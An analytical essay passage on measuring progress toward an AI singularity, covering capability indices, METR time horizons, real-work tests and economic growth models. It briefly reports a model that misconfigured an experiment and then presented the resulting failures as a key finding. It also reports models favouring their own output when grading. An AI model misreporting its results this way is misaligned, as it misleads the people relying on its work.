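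Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and the top tenth used over $7,000. According to OpenAI, its research organisation used less agent time than human time before June, but has since reached 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

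Spending is an input to research, so if it grows a hundredfold while progress keeps its old pace, the returns to research have fallen. Spending also can't double every month for long, since within a year the median researcher's would rise from $600 a day to about $2.5 million a day. Agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and researchers still did nearly all of the high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and computation may become a tighter limit.

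Epoch AI came closer to measuring output by examining the work of 41 main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's publicly available coding agent. It used language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which someone contributed contained more than 24 hours of such work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on the time saved because engineers without AI would have built less or something simpler. A change that takes longer to write also isn't necessarily worth more.

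### Estimating the strength of the loop

Even with machines doing all AI research, progress could keep slowing if improvements got harder to find faster than the machines got better at research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore tries to estimate the strength of the feedback between AI capability and AI research by multiplying three quantities: the returns to research, the rise in research effort when AI becomes more capable, and the rise in capability when algorithms improve. If the product is above one, progress accelerates without more people or chips.

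The estimated returns to research are about one, because algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and the computation for experiments have all grown roughly threefold a year. The calculation measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests on one scale. A model gains about 6.5 points when its training computation rises 2.7-fold, and the calculation assumes that a 2.7-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount. The loop then sustains itself only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least about 15%, since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is close to one.

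The available evidence suggests that each point raises productivity by about 9%. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, researchers had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at 9% a point, which makes the product about 0.56. Staff probably overestimate the benefit, and a twofold gain would make the product 0.28.

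The conclusion also depends on the other inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when every stage of building a model is counted. That would double the returns to research and raise the product to about 1.2. Faster growth in effort would lower it again, and OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. The latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did, and an acceleration would depend on what the next model adds.

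A product above one might not stay there. Suppose that half the computation in a training run goes on steps that AI is good at improving and half on steps it can't improve. The run would always need at least half the original computation, so progress would surge and then stall until AI learned to improve the other steps. Gains could also be limited to tasks that are easy to check, such as optimising code, and do little for a machine's ability to run a business or a biology laboratory. Someone who measured only the loop between algorithms and AI research would then see an explosion without knowing whether anything else had changed.

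## Measuring what machines can do

Good defined his ultraintelligent machine by how well it does intellectual work, so the most direct test for one is to give machines such work and score the results. This doesn't require estimating how much computing capacity matches a human brain, and the scores reflect hardware, algorithms and training together. But someone has to choose the tests and decide how to combine their scores.

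### Universal intelligence

In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a measure that avoids the choice by including every possible test. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent being scored, and μ is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of chess or a simulated stock market. The sum (Σ) runs over every environment that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.

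K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment μ, so it measures how complicated the environment is. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight, so one that needs a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20 bits. The weights also keep the sum finite, and the result, Υ, is a single number between 0 and 1 for any person, animal or machine. A chess program that can do nothing else gets a low score because it earns rewards in few environments.

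Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method can find K. To show that a 1,000-bit program is the shortest one, you would have to rule out all the shorter ones, some of which run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always tell such a program from one that will eventually finish. K also depends on the programming language. If a change of language shortens one environment's program by 20 bits, that environment counts about a million times as much.

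Υ also has a maximum, which is the score of an agent Hutter calls AIXI. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It would need infinite computation, so real machines could only approach its score. Taken at face value, this limit makes an intelligence explosion impossible.

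He doubts that the matter is so simple, and uses chess to explain why. Suppose perfect play has an intelligence of 1, and the best program's intelligence rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a year, without any explosion. The same programs could also be measured by 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score. A score of 0.9 then becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100, 0.999 becomes 1,000, and perfect play becomes infinite. Both scales rank the programs in the same order, but only the second has a mathematical singularity at the end of the year.

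Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since a program that gains 0.001 is only a tiny bit better. He allows that a tiny advantage might still decide which of two near-perfect agents survives, just as a split second can decide a race. The ceiling could also be so far above us that people would experience the climb towards it as an explosion. But a curve that rises to infinity is poor evidence of a singularity without an independent reason to trust the scale.

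### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In practice, researchers test AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with agreed scoring. Benchmarks wear out. Once most models score close to 100%, a benchmark can no longer show which of them is better, and a new one takes its place. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins old and new benchmarks into one scale by assuming that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

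where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 160, and a is 0.1 for both (these values are invented). A model with a capability of 150 should score 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. A model with a capability of 160 should score 95% and 50%. The same ten-point gain in capability adds seven percentage points on one benchmark and 23 on the other, so raw scores are a poor guide to the pace of progress.

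Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from published scores and its own tests. If an old model was tested on benchmarks A and B and a new model on B and C, Epoch can compare them through their results on B. The index includes only models with at least four scores.

Epoch AI's scale has arbitrary units. Epoch AI fixed them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

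In mid-September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index with a score of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. In the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart reported that Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both had 166, behind Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.1 was not a new model, but its score had risen two points in five weeks. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, so a model's score can change even when its own results have not. In November, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, took the lead with nearly equal scores.

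The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that it rose by 6 points a year before then, for models without such reasoning. The index shows this one clear acceleration, and the leading scores have since followed a nearly straight line. Epoch AI fitted that line to models released up to June 2026, and it gives 165.8 for mid-September, almost exactly what Astra scored.

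In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. It had previously found the best-fitting values, then refitted them to 500 resampled versions of the data to see how much they varied. This gave each model a range, which is awkward for comparing two models. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 162.5 with a 90% interval of 159 to 166, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 with an interval of 159 to 165. The overlap doesn't show which model was better, because an error in the difficulty of a shared benchmark would move both scores in the same direction.

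The new method is Bayesian. It starts from a range of plausible values for capabilities and difficulties, and uses the data to work out how probable each combination is. Epoch AI can then calculate the probability that one model is more capable than another. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives these direct comparisons and better-justified estimates of uncertainty as the reasons for the change.

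Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticises how the index treats perfect scores. Under the formula, a score of 99% on either of the invented benchmarks puts a model 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty, 99.9% puts it 69 points above, and 100% puts it infinitely far above. Anyone applying the formula therefore has to replace 100% with a slightly lower number, and choosing 99.9% instead of 99% raises the estimate from that benchmark by 23 points. Harder benchmarks normally hold the estimate down, but only while models still get some of the problems wrong.

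### Looking for a threshold on the index

If the recent trend continued, the best model would score about 420 at the start of 2045. Nobody could say what that score would mean, because the index has no maximum and no point that corresponds to a person. Kurzweil's calculation at least includes a point at which machines match brains.

Epoch AI could place human experts on the same scale by having them take the benchmarks, but the scores of a mathematician and a programmer would depend on which tests they took. The models' scores already vary by subject. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index and 164 on the software engineering version, where Fable 5.1 led with 167. Good's machine has to surpass people at every intellectual activity, so its weakest ability matters most. An index that combines many abilities can keep rising because of gains in mathematics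 alone, even if the weakest ability does not improve.

A better approach would be to choose one important test, such as designing AI systems, and measure how well the best human designers do on it. Epoch AI's curves could then show what index score a model would need to match them. That score would be a reasonable threshold, and the trend could suggest a date for reaching it. But the test would define the event, and the index would only help predict its date.

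A threshold far above human ability would also be hard to measure, because people write the benchmarks and have to know which answers are right. A machine that solved every problem they could set would get perfect scores, and its place on the index would depend on how Epoch AI clipped those scores. Problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as proofs that a computer can verify, postpone this difficulty. They don't help with research plans or business strategies, where judging an answer can take as much skill as producing it.

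### METR's time horizon

METR, the evaluation group whose timed software tasks Epoch AI used to count digital workers, has a measure with a more natural unit. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. To estimate it, METR assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person a few seconds and others more than eight hours. It timed skilled people doing many of the tasks, estimated the remaining times, and had AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system it then fitted a curve that can be written as

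chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which makes b about 1.15. On that curve, the model would complete 95% of tasks that take a person four minutes and 14% of those that take four hours. The horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, so the model might finish a 50-minute task in five minutes or fail after two.

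METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and faster towards the end. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI noticed that a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's estimate for recent models.

The two measures are compatible because they use the same kind of curve. METR's formula is the ECI's formula with the logarithm of human working time in place of difficulty, so a fixed gain in capability multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. Progress that follows a straight line on the index is therefore exponential in hours, and neither shape alone shows whether AI is "really" accelerating.

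The horizon could have a meaningful threshold, such as the length of a typical AI research project, but METR is running short of tasks to measure it. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. It called the estimate extremely noisy because the model could already do nearly all the tasks in its test set. The interval spans four doublings, or about 17 months of progress at the recent rate.

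By September the leading model scored 11 points higher on the ECI than Opus 4.6. If every 5 points still meant a doubling, the leading model's horizon would be around 65 hours, or eight working days. Checking this would require many tasks that take experts weeks. Having three people each do 20 tasks of 160 hours would take 9,600 hours, nearly five years of full-time work for one person. Unless METR employed a great many people at once, the models would be out of date before the work was finished.

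Very long horizons would also be hard to interpret. Suppose a machine finished 60% of day-long projects and 60% of year-long ones. If its curve stayed flat and never fell to 50%, its horizon would be infinite. That infinity would come from the scale, as with Hutter's rescaled chess scores, and the machine might still be no better than the people METR had timed.

### Tests on real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and most can be scored automatically, but much paid work has neither advantage. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed choosing tasks that people regularly do at work, judging how well AI does them, and repeating the test as AI improves. When the researcher Anson Ho tried this with his own job in February 2026, AI failed every task.

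Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, expanded this to 11 tasks from across Epoch AI, including planning research, drafting short articles and designing graphics. They graded six models against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. The highest-scoring models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

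A model that scores 65% may have met only the easy requirements, so it may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job. In one task, Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled anyone who didn't check the setup.

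Three weeks later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were nearly tied at the top of Epoch AI's own index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

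A capability index can therefore mislead like a chip's rated speed, because both describe performance under conditions that suit the test. Two models with nearly the same index score can differ by 17 points when the work requires them to gather context, use tools and judge their own results, just as two racks with the same FLOP/s can produce very different amounts of text. Developers can widen the gap between a model's score and its performance in such work by training for well-known benchmarks, a weakness that Epoch AI acknowledges in its index.

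No model met the standard on any task, but this finding slightly understates what the models can do. Hong and colleagues had earlier removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If researchers drop each task once AI can do it, AI will always fail the tasks that remain.

Counting passes also hides progress. Models that average 65% and 82% both pass no tasks, though the second is presumably much closer to passing some. The average gives earlier warning, but the number of passes is closer to what an employer wants to know, because a business that has to find and fix the remaining 18% still needs someone who could have done the whole job. If many tasks are just below the passing standard, a modest improvement could push a large number of them over it within a few months.

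Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. The same bias could distort measures that rely on AI to grade AI, including Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude does.

Epoch AI's tasks are few and come from a single employer, but a larger test supports the same conclusion. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026.

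| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Freelance projects done at least as well as by the professional |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 16.1% |

Fable 5 was the best of the three on both measures. But it completed more than twice as many projects as GPT-5.5 while scoring less than four points higher on the index. The two measures rank GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in opposite orders, though the one-point difference between them on the index is well within its margin of error. Tests of real work are better evidence about jobs. Even so, a score of 100% would show only that AI matched ordinary professionals at projects a client can order online, whereas Good's machine has to surpass everyone.

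In late 2026, a model could be close to that standard in some kinds of work and well short of it in others. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post by the management professor Ethan Mollick in One Useful Thing, describes how he asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. The model worked out how to control the lights and joystick from the code of two existing apps, then wrote six playable games at the first attempt. When Mollick asked it to start a business, it compared 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to find upcoming park and water projects that equipment sellers might bid for.

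Mollick defines artificial general intelligence as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 nearly meets this definition, but that its abilities are "jagged", meaning it does much worse than people at important parts of many tasks. He bases this on a handful of demonstrations, which are much weaker evidence than a graded test. But the pattern he describes would explain how a model could lead the index and still fail every task at Epoch AI.

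### A metric for the singularity itself

The measures so far were designed to track AI, and connecting them to a singularity requires a separate argument. In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) proposed a "formal metric" for the singularity itself, to replace expert opinion with an objective measure of progress towards it. In their view, a singularity requires a general AI that surpasses human intelligence, is copied and becomes publicly known. They think the last two conditions would follow easily, so the metric covers only the first.

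The researchers start with seven achievements, including Deep Blue's chess victory, a program's 1996 proof of an open mathematical conjecture, Watson's win on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and AlphaZero's mastery of Go from scratch. They also list nine abilities, such as learning, creativity, reasoning and the initiative to find interesting problems. They give each ability a starting probability of 50%, on the grounds that no law of nature rules it out. They then judge how strongly each achievement supports each ability and update the probabilities with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence.

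One of the nine abilities is what Lara and colleagues call holism, the ability to combine simpler intelligent parts into a higher intelligence. A program that learned the video game Breakout raises the odds of holism from even to 3 to 1. AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at Go, raises them fourfold to 12 to 1, or 92%. After all seven achievements are counted, the average across the nine abilities is 83.4%, which they interpret as the probability that general AI will arrive.

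If a general AI needs all nine abilities, the chance of it having them all can't be higher than the chance of it having the least likely one, so the average is the wrong calculation. Two abilities, including initiative, are still at 50% because none of the achievements bears on them, which limits the overall chance to at most 50%. If the abilities are independent, multiplying the nine probabilities gives 14%.

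The inputs are no more objective than the expert opinions they were meant to replace. The researchers multiply the odds that machines can learn in general by 19 because of AlphaZero alone, and they don't derive that number from any data. It would be reasonable if AlphaZero's success had been 19 times as likely in a world where machines can learn in general as in one where they can't. But AlphaZero learned board games, and a program might do that in either world.

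The metric also fails the four tests for a measure of the singularity. It tracks the confidence of the people who fill in the table rather than the abilities of any machine. No value marks a change in the world, since even 99% would mean only that those people were nearly sure. It is easy to calculate early, but it gives no warning that the event is close. And it can rise while nothing important happens, for example when a dozen more game-playing programs are added. A decade of failed attempts at general AI would not lower it, because each piece of evidence can only raise a probability or leave it unchanged.

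Lara and colleagues themselves say the 83% can't be converted into a date. They compare AI in 2019 to computing before Turing described a universal machine, when separate machines could solve particular problems but nobody had found the one that would integrate them. This comparison is more informative about the state of AI at the time than the percentage, and it doesn't depend on the metric.

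## Measuring change in the economy and in technology

Clark and Kurzweil describe a singularity as a change in the world. Chip counts and test scores measure only things that might cause such a change. Economists have looked for the change itself in output, productivity and incomes, and other researchers have counted major breakthroughs.

### Eras of growth

The economist Robin Hanson divides economic history into eras, each with its own steady growth rate. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, and about every 900 years once they farmed. World output now doubles about every 15 years. He calls each switch between eras a singularity. If another switch followed the same pattern, growth would become 60 to 250 times faster, and he expects the world economy would then double in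 a week to a month.

Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 actually gives a range of three weeks to three months. The faster range fits Hanson's earlier paper better. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In his preferred curve, growth in the industrial era is still accelerating towards a doubling time of 6.3 years.

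| Era | Doubling time, magazine article | Doubling time, fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 900 years | 909 years |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next, if the pattern repeats | A week to a month | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

The same data allow very different forecasts. A sum of four exponentials fitted almost as well as the preferred curve, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, and gave possible next doubling times from under three weeks to four years. Hanson also tried a curve of the 1/x kind, which implied a singularity in 2004 but fitted much worse.

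Two past transitions are too few to say much about a third, and the early figures are mostly guesses based on population. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had modelled this history himself, called the data "so bad" that elaborate mathematics might add little to a verbal argument. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* concludes that the record supports the possibility of a radical acceleration, but that growth over the last half-century fell far behind the long-term trend.

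Hanson's explanation of how an era begins is more useful here than his forecast. A new way of growing starts as a small part of the old economy and expands much faster than the rest. Nearly all such parts slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them, but very rarely one remakes the economy and sets its growth rate. AI computing capacity is growing fast enough to be a candidate.

### What happens when computation gets cheaper

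The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, took Kurzweil's hardware trend seriously and asked how it would affect the economy. One possibility is that computers keep doing mostly the same things at almost no cost, so their contribution to growth shrinks to nothing. The other is that digital methods take over more and more of the economy, and each part they take over then improves as fast as computers do.

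Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, roughly the percentage by which people buy more when the price falls by 1%. If the price of computation falls 40% in a year and the elasticity ε stays constant, spending on computation is multiplied by 0.6^(1−ε). The next table shows the effect of repeating this price fall for ten years, with computation starting at 2% of all spending and total spending held fixed.

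| Elasticity | Computation bought, after one year | Spending on it, after one year | Computation bought, after ten years | Share of all spending, after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 29% | Down 23% | 13 times as much | 0.16% |
| 1 | Up 67% | Unchanged | 165 times as much | 2% |
| 1.5 | Up 115% | Up 29% | 2,100 times as much | 26% |

A sector's contribution to growth is roughly its share of spending multiplied by its rate of improvement. Computation improves by about 51% a year, compounded continuously, and so adds about one percentage point to yearly growth at the start. With an elasticity of 1.5, it adds 13 points by the end of the decade. With an elasticity of 0.5, it adds less than a tenth of a point, even though people are buying 13 times as much computation as before. Someone who tracked only computing capacity would see rapid growth in both cases.

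Quiggin calls this a knife-edge, because growth stays near its usual 3% only if the elasticity is very close to one. In 2005 he thought the elasticity was slightly above one. He tentatively suggested that it might stay near one because many problems may come to resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvements require exponentially more computation. The scaling laws for language models follow much the same pattern.

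Recent purchases of AI chips probably overstate the elasticity. Performance per dollar has improved about 1.3-fold a year while production has grown 2.5-fold, which would imply an elasticity of about 3.5, far above one, if falling prices explained all the growth. But better algorithms made each operation more valuable over the same period, so companies would have wanted more chips even at a constant price. Many of the purchases are also bets on future demand. Wachter and Wachter note in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match.

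### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus found that spending had shifted slightly away from the goods whose prices fell fastest, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He thought a singularity could come more easily from production than from spending, if machines became good substitutes for labour.

In his example, the number of workers stays constant, computers and other information capital become 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. Growth accelerates slowly for decades and becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years. By then machines produce nearly all output, and part of that output pays for more machines. Wages also rise steeply, even as labour's share of income falls towards zero.

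Nordhaus defined an economic singularity as growth above 20% a year, at which output doubles in less than four years. The threshold is a round number, like Kurzweil's billion, but anyone can compare it with published statistics. He also derived six tests from the model. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) quotes his 2021 conclusion that "the economic singularity is not near" and uses three of the tests in a monthly tracker.

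| What the test requires | Nordhaus, on data to about 2015 | Stanford tracker, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour (elasticity above one) | Ambiguous; about one | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | Failed | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Passed, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Failed | Dropped; could point either way |
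| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Passed, but more than a century away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | Failed | Dropped for now; hard to measure |

The distant dates come from extending past trends in a straight line. Capital's share of income had been rising by about half a percentage point a year. In the model, growth passes 20% when that share passes 80%, which at that rate would happen around 2100. Nordhaus called this kind of projection primitive. It also fits poorly with his own theory, in which the important changes speed up.

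The fourth test may not be a good one. Nordhaus expected the ratio of capital to output to rise before a singularity. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab argues that once machines no longer need workers, each unit of capital could produce ever more output, so the ratio would fall. If so, the absence of a rise is not much evidence against a singularity.

The tracker adds indicators such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of twelve. The Lab rates an indicator as mild evidence of a transformation if it is in the top 20% of the range predicted from its earlier history, and as strong evidence if it is in the top 5%. On 1 July 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The Lab saw "no decisive evidence" overall. However, six indicators with at least mild evidence seems high, because chance alone would produce two or three.

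But the indicators overlap, and the method counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Both indicators with strong ratings, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were rising long before companies sold language models.

One of the added indicators has a natural threshold. The Lab estimates what share of each dollar spent on a product goes to capital rather than labour, counting the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would be making machines without any human work. For electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly.

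### Tasks that resist automation

Productivity can stay ordinary while machines improve enormously, because some work still depends on people. Suppose a product needs an hour of human work on each of ten tasks, and machines learn to do nine of the tasks instantly and for free. Each unit then takes one hour of human work instead of ten, so the same workforce can make ten times as much. Output would not rise any further if the machines became a billion times faster, because people would still need an hour for the remaining task.

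In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones base their model on the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slow-improving services grow. Growth is limited by work that is essential but hard to improve.

In their model, growth can stay steady even when automation is nearly complete. Suppose machines take on 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. If every product needs all the tasks in fixed proportions and machine work is free, the human work per product falls by 2% a year, so output per worker rises by about 2% a year. Growth stays at this rate as the automated share of tasks rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%. In one of their examples, where the proportions are less rigid, workers still earn about two-thirds of all income in the long run, because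 the few things people do are scarce and everything else is cheap.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in the preliminary draft *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate what would have happened in the US if machines had kept improving at their actual rates since 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks. By 2023, private business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. If this is right, most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks rather than from improving them at tasks they already did, which is a serious problem for any measure based on computing capacity alone. The estimate is rough because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to find out which tasks had been taken over and when, a step they call "heroic".

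Their forecasts depend on how quickly the remaining human tasks disappear. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines take over the last human tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise expects no acceleration until machines do the vast majority of these tasks.

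The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of this reasoning but expects automation to come sooner. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Only the first meets Nordhaus's definition of a singularity. The disagreement is largely about which jobs machines will be able to do and when, which a forecast of computing capacity can't settle.

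### Productivity in 2026

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. This growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. At that rate, output per hour would take 33 years to double, whereas the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months.

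A rise of 2.1% is still better than the recent past. According to Fortune (2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. He thinks companies are moving from investing in new technology without much visible benefit to a "harvest phase". CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* disputes this. In the boom of the late 1990s, output growth rose to about 5% a year. Recent productivity growth looks more like that of 2009, when hours of work fell faster than output.

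AI may not yet be used in enough of the economy to show up in productivity figures. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that by mid-2025 people were using generative AI in only 5.7% of US working hours. If it made them a third more productive in those hours, output per hour across the economy would rise by about 1.9% in total, spread over the years the change took. A rise that small is hard to distinguish from normal variation in the figures. The share of hours in which people use AI has probably risen since then.

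Where programmers use AI heavily, coding activity rises more than software releases or downloads. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. The model of essential tasks could explain the gap between coding and releases. If coding took 36% of the work on a release, and programmers did that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before, they would produce 1.3 times as many releases. Nobody has shown that this is the reason, and the 180% is the top of a range, but the pattern is what Aghion and his co-authors would expect. The weaker response in downloads suggests another limit, since people have only so much time for new software and so much interest in it.

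### Whether the figures come too late

Economic statistics describe the past, so they could confirm a singularity only after it had begun. Suppose a new kind of machine production makes up 0.1% of world output and doubles every month, while the rest of the economy stands still. After five months it has added about 3% to output, which could be mistaken for ordinary growth in a good year. After ten months it is as large as everything else. A statistician who waited for two quarters of reliable figures would miss most of the transition.

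The figures also change after publication. In February 2026, US officials revised the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Since output had kept growing, the revision made productivity look much higher.

Hanson's forecast allows a little more warning. If the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, relative to the growth rates involved, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. It might grow a millionfold within two more years. Growth figures would be good evidence that a singularity was happening, but they would give too little warning to anyone who needed a decade to prepare.

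This defence can excuse any lack of evidence, so anyone who relies on it ought to say what evidence should appear earlier. One candidate is a rise in interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer them more. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated the ten-year real interest rate as neutral in June 2026 and as mild evidence in July. Another candidate is investment. Wachter and Wachter infer from spending projected through 2027 that companies are preparing for a possible boom that would raise productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. Both indicators can change before output does, but they measure what investors believe, and investors have been wrong about technology before.

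### Counting breakthroughs

The physicist Theodore Modis has tried to measure the pace of change from the gaps between major events. In 2002 he combined thirteen lists of turning points into 28 milestones, most of them clusters of events, ranging from the Big Bang to the Internet. Kurzweil used these data for some of the charts in his 2005 book.

Modis assumes that all the milestones are equally important and scores each one by dividing 1 by the number of years until the next. The cluster around 1950, which includes the transistor and the structure of DNA, came 45 years before the cluster around 1995, which includes the Internet and the human genome, so it scores 1/45, or 0.022. An exponential curve and the bell-shaped curve that goes with S-shaped growth fit the scores about equally well, except at the most recent point, which the exponential overshoots.

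In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) reports that an exponential curve predicted five more milestones, in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, but that none of them arrived. A second curve puts the next two in about 2033 and 2078, and Modis concludes that the pace of change has peaked.

AI's results in 2026 make the claim of a peak harder to accept. In November, mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Modis suggested that a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and other fields might qualify as a milestone around 2033. If this proof and the results that Clark cites belong to a milestone dated 2026, it came seven years earlier than Modis's curve predicted and 17 years later than the exponential predicted. The exponential forecast would still be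 wrong, because it required five milestones by 2021 and this would be only one of them.

Perhaps a mathematical proof should not count as a milestone. The 28 milestones include the invention of zero and decimals, which changed how ordinary people traded and kept records, but no individual theorem. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would change very little outside mathematics, partly because mathematicians have long since worked out what would follow if it were true. It may matter more as evidence of what machines can do, in which case it belongs with the tests of capability.

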